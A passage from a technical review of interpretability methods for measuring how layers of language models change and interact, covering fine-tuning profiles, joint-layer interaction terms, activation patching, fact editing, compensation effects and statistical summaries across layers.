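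Like an average over layers, a single slope can hide the shape of a profile. It can be positive even when the last layer didn't change most. SimCSE is a training objective that teaches a model to give similar vectors to two slightly altered versions of the same text. When Billa used it to fine-tune Pythia-160M, the distance was 0.13 at the first depth, 1.18 at relative depth 0.40, 1.14 at 0.90 and only 0.57 at the output. The slope was still +0.42 because the first value was so low.

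Because changes accumulate in the residual stream, activations could differ more towards the output even if fine-tuning had altered each layer equally.

### The last layer's share

Billa also measures change as one minus CKA and reports how much of the total appears at the last layer. Averaged over objectives and training set-ups, this share was 41% in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2 medium (the paper's text gives 42% and 99%). The total is the sum over the seven sampled depths, so the figures don't mean that the last layer's own weights caused that share of the change.

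These percentages depend heavily on the choice of measure. The next table gives the last layer's share for one standard run of each model on its original pretraining objective, calculated from Billa's detailed results. An even split over seven depths would give each 14%.

| Model | Share by Procrustes distance | Share by CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 27% | 44% |
| Pythia-160M | 28% | 59% |
| OPT-125M | 56% | about 100% |
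| GPT-2 medium | 62% | 99% |

For small changes, one minus CKA grows roughly with the square of the Procrustes distance, so CKA exaggerates differences between layers. If six depths each have a distance of 1 and the last has a distance of 3, the last accounts for 3/9 of the total, or 33%. Squaring the distances raises its share to 9/15, or 60%. GPT-2's change is more concentrated than BERT's by either measure, but nearly all of it occurs at the last layer only when measured with CKA.

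### Equal updates for every layer

Late layers are closer to the output, where the loss is computed, and may receive larger updates for that reason alone. Billa tested this with a control that rescales every layer's update after each training step so that

size of update / size of weights = 0.001

while keeping the update's direction. A layer whose weights have a norm of 50 therefore moves by 0.05, and one with a norm of 20 moves by 0.02. If unequal updates caused the whole pattern, the slope should disappear.

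Billa ran the control on five models with four objectives each. Three models have sequential blocks (attention first, then the MLP), and two have parallel blocks (both at once). The table gives the slopes for two of the objectives.

| Model | Block type | Pretraining objective, standard | Pretraining objective, equal updates | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
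| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

Across all four objectives, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for sequential blocks and, by Billa's count, in 2 of 8 for parallel ones. Counting a near-zero slope of +0.018 in Pythia as positive would make it 3 of 8. In models with parallel blocks, much of the standard profile therefore seems to come from the optimiser giving layers updates of different sizes.

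Unequal updates also matter in the cases where the slope remains after updates are equalized. In BERT-base on its pretraining objective, equalizing updates hardly changed the slope, but all layers changed more. The distance at the last depth was 5 times that at the first depth in the standard run and only 1.8 times under equal updates. The same ratio fell from about 40 to 4 in OPT-125M and from about 10 to 4 in GPT-2. Later layers still changed more, but the change was much less concentrated in them. Some of the difference in BERT could also come from training time, since its standard runs lasted three times as long.

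The control makes layers take equal steps, but their total movement can still differ because steps in a consistent direction add up while random ones largely cancel. After 15,625 steps of 0.001, a layer that always moved in the same direction would be more than 15 times the initial size of its weights from its starting point, while one that moved at random would be only about 0.125 times that size away. Billa suggests that objectives such as SimCSE give early layers in left-to-right models almost no gradient, so that the control enlarges mostly noise. Some of the negative slopes may therefore be artefacts of the control.

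The contrast between block types also differed in larger models. On the pretraining objective, the slope under equal updates was +0.099 in OPT-1.3B, which has sequential blocks, and +0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, which has parallel ones. Both slopes are positive, and the parallel model has the larger one, which reverses the order in the small models. With only one controlled run for each larger model, it's hard to say how the pattern changes with size. The five small models also differ in training data and tokeniser, so block type may not explain the differences between them.

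### Where fine-tuning has its effect

The layers that make fine-tuning work are not necessarily the ones whose activations change most. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) tested this by restoring small groups of neighbouring layers in a fine-tuned model to their earlier weights. If this raises the loss a lot, the changes to those layers were important.

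The most important layers tended to be those whose activations already differed most from their neighbours' before fine-tuning. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the activations shifted noticeably between layers 8 and 14 and changed little after layer 15. The rank correlation between a layer's similarity to its neighbours and the loss after restoring it was between −0.84 and −0.88 on five datasets. The correlation was much weaker in the base model, between −0.31 and +0.15, so the pattern may hold only for models that have already had some fine-tuning.

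This fits with Billa's results if changes to the middle layers alter the input to later layers and their effects build up towards the output. But the two studies used different models and objectives, and neither made both measurements on the same runs.

In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued training a 28-layer Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on Chinese text, varying which layers they trained. Training the first half and freezing the second gave an average of 29.4% on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test. Training every layer gave 26.6%, and training only the second half gave 25.4%. All three results are poor, since guessing would score 25%, but they are still a reason not to choose layers to train just because those layers usually change most.

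Billa's own test of this was inconclusive. He placed small trainable additions either at the layers with the largest changes or at random layers, keeping the number of trainable parameters the same. For Mamba, the layers with the largest changes did better than random layers in most comparisons, but the results for BERT were mixed. Spreading the additions over all layers usually did better than either.

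### Early and late convergence

During pretraining, layers also differ in when they reach their final state. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, measured this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used CKA to compare each attention and MLP part's updates with its updates at the end of training.

Earlier layers converged sooner in models of every size. After 20% of training, the average similarity to the final state in the largest model was about 0.8 for MLP updates and 0.7 for attention updates, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the largest model as stable by then, although 0.7 is somewhat low for that description. Larger models converge faster on average mainly because their later layers converge much earlier than those of small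 models.

A deep layer's outputs can keep changing while earlier layers are still learning, so late convergence does not prove that the deep layer's own weights are still changing.

One of their averages was misleading until they separated the layers. They measured the effective rank of the gradients as a share of the available dimensions. This share was generally higher in larger models, but the average for attention in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was lower than in smaller ones. The layer-by-layer results suggested that this was because the share falls once a layer settles, and the large model's layers had already settled while many in the smaller models had not. The average therefore reflected how many layers were still changing as well as how each one learned.

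### Learning in single attention heads

Components within a single layer can develop differently. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) tracks individual heads through the training of a two-layer attention-only transformer.

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set to preserve its loss. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the current loss. The coefficient is

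λ = −log₂[V(t/2) / V(t)]

as t approaches zero. If the loss is a², the allowed values of a run from −√t to √t. Halving t divides the length of this range by √2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is a² + b², the allowed settings form a circle whose area halves with t, so λ is 1. A third parameter that had no effect on the loss would leave λ at 1. The coefficient therefore counts complexity that affects the loss, not the raw number of parameters.

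The refined version varies only one component's weights, such as those of a single head. Researchers can also measure the loss on a chosen kind of text. They estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the current ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

The heads' coefficients started out similar and then diverged. Groups of heads with similarly shaped curves closely matched the functions that Wang and colleagues had identified separately. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, had lower coefficients than heads that memorised common sequences of words. Both kinds were in the second layer, so an average for that layer would have combined heads that developed quite differently.

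The coefficient also depended on the choice of text. At the end of training, two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on the general text collection, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. When Wang and colleagues disabled each head, the examples most affected by the loss of the head with the higher code coefficient more often involved syntax and punctuation, which supports the idea that it had specialised.

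The estimates assume that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the estimates' ranking of the heads more than their exact values. A head's role can also come to depend on other layers. For example, some heads in the first layer gradually began to support heads in the second that match nested brackets. Separate coefficients can't fully describe this joint computation.

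### Geometric phases beneath a smooth loss

Some changes during pretraining appear at many depths at once. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank of activations in OLMo and Pythia models, using 15,000 web texts. Their main measurements use only the last layer's activations at the last token of each text.

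The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases. It first dropped sharply, then grew by a factor of two to three, then declined again. Li and colleagues found the same sequence in intermediate layers. Measuring only the last layer is therefore a reasonable way to track when the phases occur, although its values may differ from those of other layers.

The phases coincided with changes in what the Pythia models could do. As effective rank grew, the models' predictions matched the statistics of short phrases in their training data more closely, with the closest match near the end of that phase. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came later, while effective rank was falling.

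This is only a correlation, and another of their experiments is a reason to interpret it cautiously. They removed the ten directions in which the activations varied most, which have a large influence on effective rank. Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, hardly changed, going from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those ten directions reduced it to 22.5%, about the same as guessing. The information needed for the test was evidently spread over many weaker directions, so effective rank could change a lot while most of that information remained intact.

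The initial drop also happened while the learning rate was increasing, so the training schedule may have partly caused it. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a simplified model trained with ordinary gradient descent, provided that some outputs were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than possible outputs. The phases can therefore arise without a transformer's many layers, which may help explain why they look similar at different depths.

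## Computation that needs several layers at once

A layer profile can be accurate at every layer without showing how the layers depend on one another. The table shows three invented two-layer networks that each output 8 for an input of 0.

| Network | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Output lost without layer 1 | Output lost without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | three times its input (6) | 8 | 6 |
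| B | 2 | always 6 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 8 | whatever is missing from 8 (0) | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B have the same updates, 2 and 6, so no measurement of their activations on this input can distinguish them. Removing one layer at a time distinguishes them, but it fails for network C, where each layer looks useless even though removing both would reduce the output from 8 to 0. It also overcounts in network A, where the two losses add up to 14 although the whole output is 8, because 6 of the 8 depends on both layers and is counted twice. Probes that read several layers at once wouldn't help, since they measure what information the layers hold, not whether one layer's computation depends on another's.

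### Isolating the joint part

To find the joint part, a researcher runs the two layers in every combination and subtracts what each does alone:

U = F(1,2) − F(1) − F(2) + F(none)

F(1,2) is the result with both layers, F(1) and F(2) are the results with only one, and F(none) is the untouched input h. The last term is there because F(1) and F(2) both contain h, so subtracting them removes it once too often. With g₁ and g₂ as the layers' updates, the four results are

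F(1,2) = h + g₁(h) + g₂(h + g₁(h))

F(1) = h + g₁(h)

F(2) = h + g₂(h)

F(none) = h

and nearly everything cancels:

U = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

U is therefore the change in layer 2's update that layer 1 causes. In network A, the two layers together give 8, layer 1 alone gives 2 and layer 2 alone gives 0, so U is 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6. In network B, U is 8 − 2 − 6 + 0 = 0, and the layers are independent. In network C, U is −8, because each layer makes the other unnecessary.

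Layer 2 of network A only multiplies its input by a constant. A large U shows that one layer depends on another, but the dependence may be as simple as amplification.

For three layers, one takes the result of all three, subtracts the results of the three pairs, adds back the results of the single layers and subtracts the input. Suppose network A gets a third layer that adds its own input, which doubles the output to 16. The three-layer term is

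16 − (8 + 4 + 0) + (2 + 0 + 0) − 0 = 6

The other 10 consists of 2 from layer 1 alone, 6 from layers 1 and 2 together, and 2 from layers 1 and 3 together. The number of combinations doubles with each extra layer, so a six-layer term needs 64.

### Joint computation during training

In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured these terms at successive checkpoints of five Pythia models, OLMo-1B, and Amber-7B, for every window of two to six adjacent layers. They computed U for each token in a sample of Wikipedia text. Because updates can grow during training whether or not layers interact, they divided the length of U by the length of the update that the window's last layer writes when all the others are present. In network A this gives 6/6, or 1.

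| Layers in window | Pythia-6.9B, first checkpoint | Pythia-6.9B, last checkpoint | Amber-7B, first checkpoint | Amber-7B, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The figure rose in all 35 combinations of model and window size. In Pythia-1.4B, the rise began only after about 2.1 billion tokens of training. Pythia's first checkpoint is the untrained network, but OLMo's earliest released checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens, so OLMo's growth may be understated.

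These are averages over all windows in a model, so they don't show where the joint terms are strongest. In Pythia-410M, the strongest were in a band of early layers.

The ratio reported as 0.54 can exceed 1, so it doesn't mean 54% of the last layer's computation. Suppose layer 2 would write 6 without layer 1 but writes only 1 with it. Then U is 1 − 6 = −5, and dividing its size by the actual update gives 5, or 500%. Joint and separate contributions can have opposite directions and partly cancel, so either can be larger than their total.

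The figures of 1.40 for six layers and 0.54 for two don't show that Pythia-6.9B relies more on groups of six. The six-layer term adds and subtracts 32 versions of the last layer's update, each computed with a different set of earlier layers missing. If these versions were unrelated vectors of equal length, the figure would be about 5.7 (√32) for six layers and 1.4 (√2) for two. Trained layers may also respond erratically to inputs they never received in training, which alone could raise the figures for larger windows. Kim and Lim acknowledge that skipping layers creates artificial states, and they advise against comparing growth ratios across window sizes.

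They also tested whether the joint part, U, matters to the model's output by subtracting it from the residual stream just after the window and running the remaining layers. For two layers, this leaves h + g₁(h) + g₂(h), which is what the layers would produce if they ran side by side on the same input. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting U did more damage than subtracting the random vector in all 35 cases. In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the three-layer term multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. The difference was sometimes small, as in Amber-7B's four-layer windows (1.1 against 1.04).

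This is good evidence that the joint part isn't an algebraic leftover, but the control is lenient, because activations tend to vary in a limited set of directions that a random vector mostly misses. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) met the same problem when judging how unusual the angles between layers' updates were. A cosine of −0.1 would be six standard deviations from the average for random vectors, but the paper's typical case was only about three standard deviations away when the comparison vectors came from the layers' real outputs. Subtracting a joint term taken from a different token would test Kim and Lim's result more strictly.

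Measuring only adjacent layers leaves most combinations untested. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, of which 31 are adjacent, and 906,192 sets of six, of which 27 are consecutive. Adjacent layers may also be unusual. In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues examined, the updates of adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or aligned. Some of what Kim and Lim measured could therefore be one layer cancelling the previous layer's update, since the length of U is the same whether a layer builds on an earlier update or undoes it. Csordás and colleagues did compare distant pairs when they skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, but not sets of three or more.

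The joint term is also a limited guide to which layers can be removed from a model without much damage. In Amber-7B, it predicted the damage from removing blocks of layers moderately well (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.57), while CKA was no help. But layers that interact weakly can still do essential work separately. In Pythia-1B, the pair with the weakest interaction was the first two layers that Kim and Lim tested, and removing them raised perplexity from 30 to 233.

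### Windows in activation patching

Researchers who use activation patching must also choose whether to restore one layer or several. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located facts in GPT-2 XL by adding noise to a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" and restoring the original MLP outputs in a window of neighbouring layers. Restoring a window of early-middle layers did the most to recover the correct answer.

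Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated this experiment. They also patched each layer separately and added up the effects over the same windows. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of patching the layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the summed effects. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

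The excess could mean that the layers in the window perform a computation together. But restoring a whole window also stops corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, which could raise the score even if the layers didn't store the fact jointly. Using a window also makes it harder to tell which layer matters. If only layer 15 mattered, every ten-layer window containing it would score highly, and the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide.

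The method of corruption matters at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda used noise, the peak was two to five times higher than when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. This is sensible as long as researchers don't conclude from small individual effects that the layers are unimportant. Layers that can restore the answer only together would each show little effect alone.

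Later work has shown that even patching a single component can include joint effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared copying a component's activation from a corrupted run into a working one with copying it the other way. The difference between the two scores is

output with everything from the working run − output with only the component from it − output with only the rest from it + output with everything from the corrupted run

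This has the same form as U, with the component and the rest of the network in place of the two layers. It is zero if their effects on the output are additive.

In GPT-2 small, the two scores ranked attention heads almost identically when the original and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural (a rank correlation of 0.996). The rankings were less similar when the prompts differed more. One common test uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

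Neither score finds every important head on this task. Some heads in GPT-2 small take over when the heads that normally copy the name are disabled, and a negative interaction hides these backups from the score that corrupts a working run. The opposite score is close to zero for heads that detect the repeated name, because they matter only while other heads are also working. Adding up the scores of single heads also doesn't predict the effect of replacing many heads at once. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads did less damage than replacing only the 26 that researchers had identified as the circuit for the task.

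It is less certain how much this matters for any given pair of heads. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) studied which interactions researchers can detect by patching one place at a time. They described possible mechanisms with cubic polynomials and assumed that each patched component affects the later ones linearly. In this idealised case, single patches miss 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible mechanisms when there are two components and 71.4% when there are five. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches never missed an interaction of this kind completely. But in 171 runs, the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both places together.

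Kadu and colleagues then directly measured the interaction between a head that suppresses the repeated name and a later head that copies the right one. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The change was also small in a repeat on 24 new prompts. An interaction that single patches miss can therefore be negligible, although this test covers one connection in a small model, with the later head's output held fixed.

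### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers where patching locates a fact are the best place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew. For each fact, they measured how much restoring a five-layer window of MLP outputs brought back the right answer. They then used ROME, which rewrites one matrix in one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

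Edits were no more successful at layers where patching had located the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the patching result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching result raised this to only 94.8%.

Those percentages make the contrast look starker than it is. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from ROME's failures at the last layer. The choice of layer leaves only 5.3% of the variation unexplained, and the patching result explains about a fiftieth of that. The other tests, which included fine-tuning and tasks such as erasing a fact, provide stronger evidence for the conclusion. In those tests, the choice of layer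 explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for patching to explain, but patching never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

A fact-by-fact comparison shows that the patching effect at a layer is unrelated to how well edits to that layer work. Averaging over facts helped to hide this. The average patching effect is highest in the early-middle layers, and edits there work well on average, so the two results seemed to support each other.

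Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. They also tried editing five layers at once to match the patching window, but the editing results agreed no better with the patching results. Patching can still correctly identify where the original model carries a fact, but a successful edit at a layer is weak evidence that the fact was there.

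### Later layers that compensate

Removing a layer can also understate its role because later layers change their updates in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one attention part with that part's output on another prompt, then calculated how much each later part's update directly contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer.

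After the attention part of layer 18 was disabled, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less. This compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that directly contributes 10 points might therefore lower the score by only 3. Early layers contribute little directly, and the last layers have few layers after them to compensate, so measuring layers by removing them one at a time may make the middle of a network look more dispensable than it is.

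Later layers can compensate for a removed layer without detecting the damage. Suppose layer 1 adds 10 and layer 2 always subtracts 70% of its input. The output is then 3. Without layer 1 it is 0, so removing layer 1 lowers the output by only 3, although layer 1 contributed 10. Layer 2 seems to restore the other 7, but only because it has nothing left to subtract. The joint term is 3 − 10 − 0 + 0 = −7.

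Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what researchers call self-repair works this way. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. Instead of only deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). They then measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions in the weights, and fitted

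contribution = own part + γλ

If a component's own part is 1 and its γ is −3, it contributes −2 when the signal is present and +1 without it. The component seems to compensate for the missing signal, but its response to the signal hasn't changed. Of 81 directions, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those the response opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two other strengths fairly well, which is better evidence for a steady response than a single deletion could provide.

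The behaviour of neighbouring layers on ordinary text fits this account. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's update up or down, the next layer's opposition to it rose and fell almost in proportion. This opposition was absent early in OLMo 7B's training and began to appear by about a fifth of the way through.

But a fixed opposition may not explain every case. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a single-token answer, and chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a more mixed picture in Pythia-410M, where removing ten retrieval heads one at a time gradually weakened the effect of the heads that suppress copying, and also increased the contribution of backup heads. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so that response must depend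 partly on changes elsewhere in the network.

Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Performance sometimes dropped just after the missing layer and recovered by the output, but one model typically did not recover from changes to its early layers. A removal score can therefore understate a layer's contribution by an amount that depends on the layer's position, so no single correction will work for the whole profile.

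### Features that span layers

All these methods start from layers or heads and look for interactions between them. Another approach is to learn features that can span several layers. A per-layer transcoder is a small network trained to imitate one MLP by reading its input and predicting its output through a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. A concept that several layers reinforce can then appear once instead of many times, which makes diagrams of the computation much smaller.

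Cross-layer features could help when neighbouring layers oppose each other. A feature learned from one layer's output may represent something that the next layer immediately removes. Patrawala and colleagues point out that a cross-layer feature can include both the original update and its correction.

The two kinds of transcoder can imitate a network about equally well. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLPs of an image model with each kind and found very similar classification accuracy. Both worked well in the late layers but worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image. Only the cross-layer version gives separate contributions from each layer to each later one. Those contributions don't always match the steps in the original network, though, and accuracy doesn't measure whether they do.

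Suppose a two-layer network has four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. Layer 1 computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and layer 2 outputs 1 if both are true. Four of the 16 possible input combinations give an output of 1. A cross-layer transcoder can learn one layer-1 feature for each of those four combinations and have each feature write the final answer directly into layer 2's output. The transcoder then reproduces the network's output perfectly with no active features in layer 2, but it represents the two-step computation as a sum of one-step rules.

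Training can produce this solution because the usual objective favors accurate imitation with few active features. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little or no penalty. Some versions also penalize how strongly a feature writes, but they measure this as the length of a single vector that combines its writes to all layers. Writing equally strongly to four layers then incurs only twice the penalty of writing to one, while four separate features, each writing to one layer, would incur four times the penalty.

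Applying the interaction formula to the original network reveals the error. For each of the four positive inputs, the output is 1 with both layers and 0 with either layer alone, so the joint term is 1. But the transcoder's diagram shows no step from layer 1 to layer 2.

It's harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows their true steps in advance. In GPT-2 small, one cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, whereas jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. We would expect this difference if early features were taking over later steps, but the evidence is indirect. A stronger test would block information from passing between two layers of the original model and check whether the behaviour persists. It should persist if the later layer doesn't use what the earlier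 one computed.

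## Choosing the level at which to measure

In a hypothetical study, a researcher wants to know whether fine-tuning a 32-layer model on customer-service conversations has changed how it handles requests for medical advice. She runs 300 medical requests and 300 other requests through the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after. After every layer, she measures the distance between the two versions' residual streams at the last token. She then calculates a contrast for each layer, which is the average distance for medical requests minus the average distance for the others. A positive contrast means that fine-tuning changed the model's activations at that layer more for medical requests than for other requests.

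### Whether, where or why

If researchers claim only that something changed between two versions of a network, one number for the whole network is enough. Comparing the two versions' answers might show the change without measuring activations. To say where the change happened, researchers need a value for each layer, and to say what caused it, they need an experiment.

In one such experiment, *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaces one layer's activations in one version of the model with those from the other and checks how much the preference for human-approved answers shifts. This shows where a difference takes effect, but fine-tuning may have created it elsewhere. Suppose fine-tuning changed layer 5 so that it marks medical requests, and layer 20 turns that mark into a cautious answer. Copying layer 20's output from the fine-tuned model into the original would make the original's answer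 cautious, even though fine-tuning never changed layer 20's weights.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy weights instead of activations. In the example, copying layer 20's weights would do nothing, while copying layer 5's would reproduce the cautious answer. When they applied the method to instruction following, the likely sources were in early layers, and attention heads in the middle layers collected the signal and passed it on. Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so they screened neurons with an estimate that multiplies each weight's change by its gradient.

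Both methods create a hybrid model that no training run produced, and it can behave unlike either original. In one test from *Represented but misread* (2026), inserting a fine-tuned model's states into the base model at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. A large effect from a swap is therefore weak evidence that the swapped layer explains the difference between the two models.

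### Spread out or concentrated

The researcher should decide what kind of change she expects before she looks at the results. The mean is best at detecting weak changes across many layers, and testing each layer separately is best at detecting a strong change in one layer, as the earlier detection calculation showed. A third option is to divide each of the 32 contrasts by its noise and sum the squares. With independent noise, this detects a single layer shifted by four times its noise about 53% of the time, compared with 17% for the mean and 85% for separate tests. Because the contrasts are squared, rises in some layers can't cancel falls in others.

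*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows that, for a large number of tests L, the sum of squares is close to optimal if at least about √L of them contain an effect, and the maximum is close to optimal if no more than about the fourth root of L do. For 32 layers, these thresholds are about six layers and two layers. They are only rough guides, because the result is for very large L. The choice between the sum and the maximum matters more for a model's 1,024 attention heads than for its 32 layers.

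Fisher's method is another way to find widespread effects. It combines the p-values of the separate tests into

−2 Σ ln p

If all 32 layers had p = 0.25, none would be close to significant alone, but Fisher's method would give a sum of 88.7, above the 5% threshold of 83.7 for independent tests. In *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016) compared many rules for combining p-values on simulated data with up to 16 tests. Taking the smallest p-value generally worked best when few tests contained an effect, and Fisher's method usually worked best otherwise.

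In the invented study, the residual stream carries early changes forward, so the researcher expects a difference across many layers and plans to use the mean. A single summary statistic chosen in advance needs no correction for testing many layers, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out about its own test.

### Putting layers on one scale

Suppose the contrast is 0.020 at layer 30 and 0.006 at layer 9, and that it varies from sample to sample by 0.012 at layer 30 and by 0.0015 at layer 9. Dividing each contrast by its own variation gives 1.7 for layer 30 and 4.0 for layer 9, so the evidence for a change is much stronger at layer 9, even though the contrast is larger at layer 30.

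This step is essential when the summary is a maximum. Without it, the noisiest layer would usually have the largest value, and a real change in a quieter layer would rarely stand out. The standardised value measures how certain a change is rather than how large, so the researcher should also report the original contrasts.

To claim that medical requests specifically affect the late layers, she also needs something like the equal-update control, because the optimiser may simply have given those layers larger updates.

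### Matching the summary to the claim

| Claim | Suitable summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Medical requests changed more than others overall | Mean | Opposite changes cancel |
| The same, with some layers measured more precisely | Weighted mean | Depends on the weights |
| At least one layer changed | Maximum | Misses weak, widespread changes |
| Certain requests changed more than the rest | Rank-based vote across layers | Ignores the size of differences |
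| The change begins near layer 9 | Full profile | Needs correction for 32 values |

A mean can also misrepresent the typical layer. In one set of patching results in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), covering 60 cases at many layers, the mean recovery was 0.207 but the median was zero, so at least half of the individual measurements showed no recovery.

To compare two methods across layers, *The Reference Matters* (2026) reports the share of layers at which one method wins and each method's median and worst accuracy. Its own method won at every layer tested on three kinds of network and at 82.7% of layers on a fourth. These measures show how much the result depends on the choice of layer, which comparing only each method's best layer would not.

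### Votes instead of averages

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) compared ways of combining data influence scores across layers. These scores estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model. One common estimate, TracIn, is the dot product of the gradients for a training example and a validation example. A negative score suggests that training on the first example makes the model worse on the second. Researchers usually average these scores over layers and validation examples, so a few large scores can dominate and scores with opposite signs can cancel.

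They tested two alternatives. Rank sorts the training examples from most to least harmful, separately for each layer and validation example, then adds up their positions, counting from zero. Vote gives k votes to the most harmful example, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. The two methods can give different results when layers disagree. Suppose that, among 1,000 training examples, one is the most harmful at three layers and the least harmful at a fourth, while another is 101st at all four. The first example's positions add up to 999 and the second's to 400, so Rank treats the second as more harmful. With k = 50, Vote gives the first 150 votes and the second none.

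Vitel and Chhabra added noisy examples to eight language datasets, fine-tuned four models, removed the 30% of training examples that scored as most harmful, and trained again. In Mistral 7B, Vote improved on the mean for TracIn and for DataInf, a method that also accounts for curvature, but it made results worse for a version based on cosine similarity. When TracIn used only the classification head, the final part that produces the answer, Vote moved it from 12th to first among the configurations.

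Part of this improvement may come from filtering, because Rank and Vote ignore validation examples that the model got wrong, whereas the mean includes them. Applying the same filter to the mean would show how much of the gain comes from voting.

The best layers also differed between models. With DataInf and the mean, they were the last quarter of the attention layers in RoBERTa-Large and the second quarter in Mistral 7B. In Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of method and layers did better than removing examples at random, so choosing different layers doesn't help if the scores don't work.

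These results conflict with a 2022 study by Yeh and colleagues, who favoured the word embeddings at the start of the network. They argued that when training examples push a weight in opposite directions, their gradients are large but the weight barely moves, so influence scores based on that weight are misleading. Embeddings have the least cancellation of this kind.

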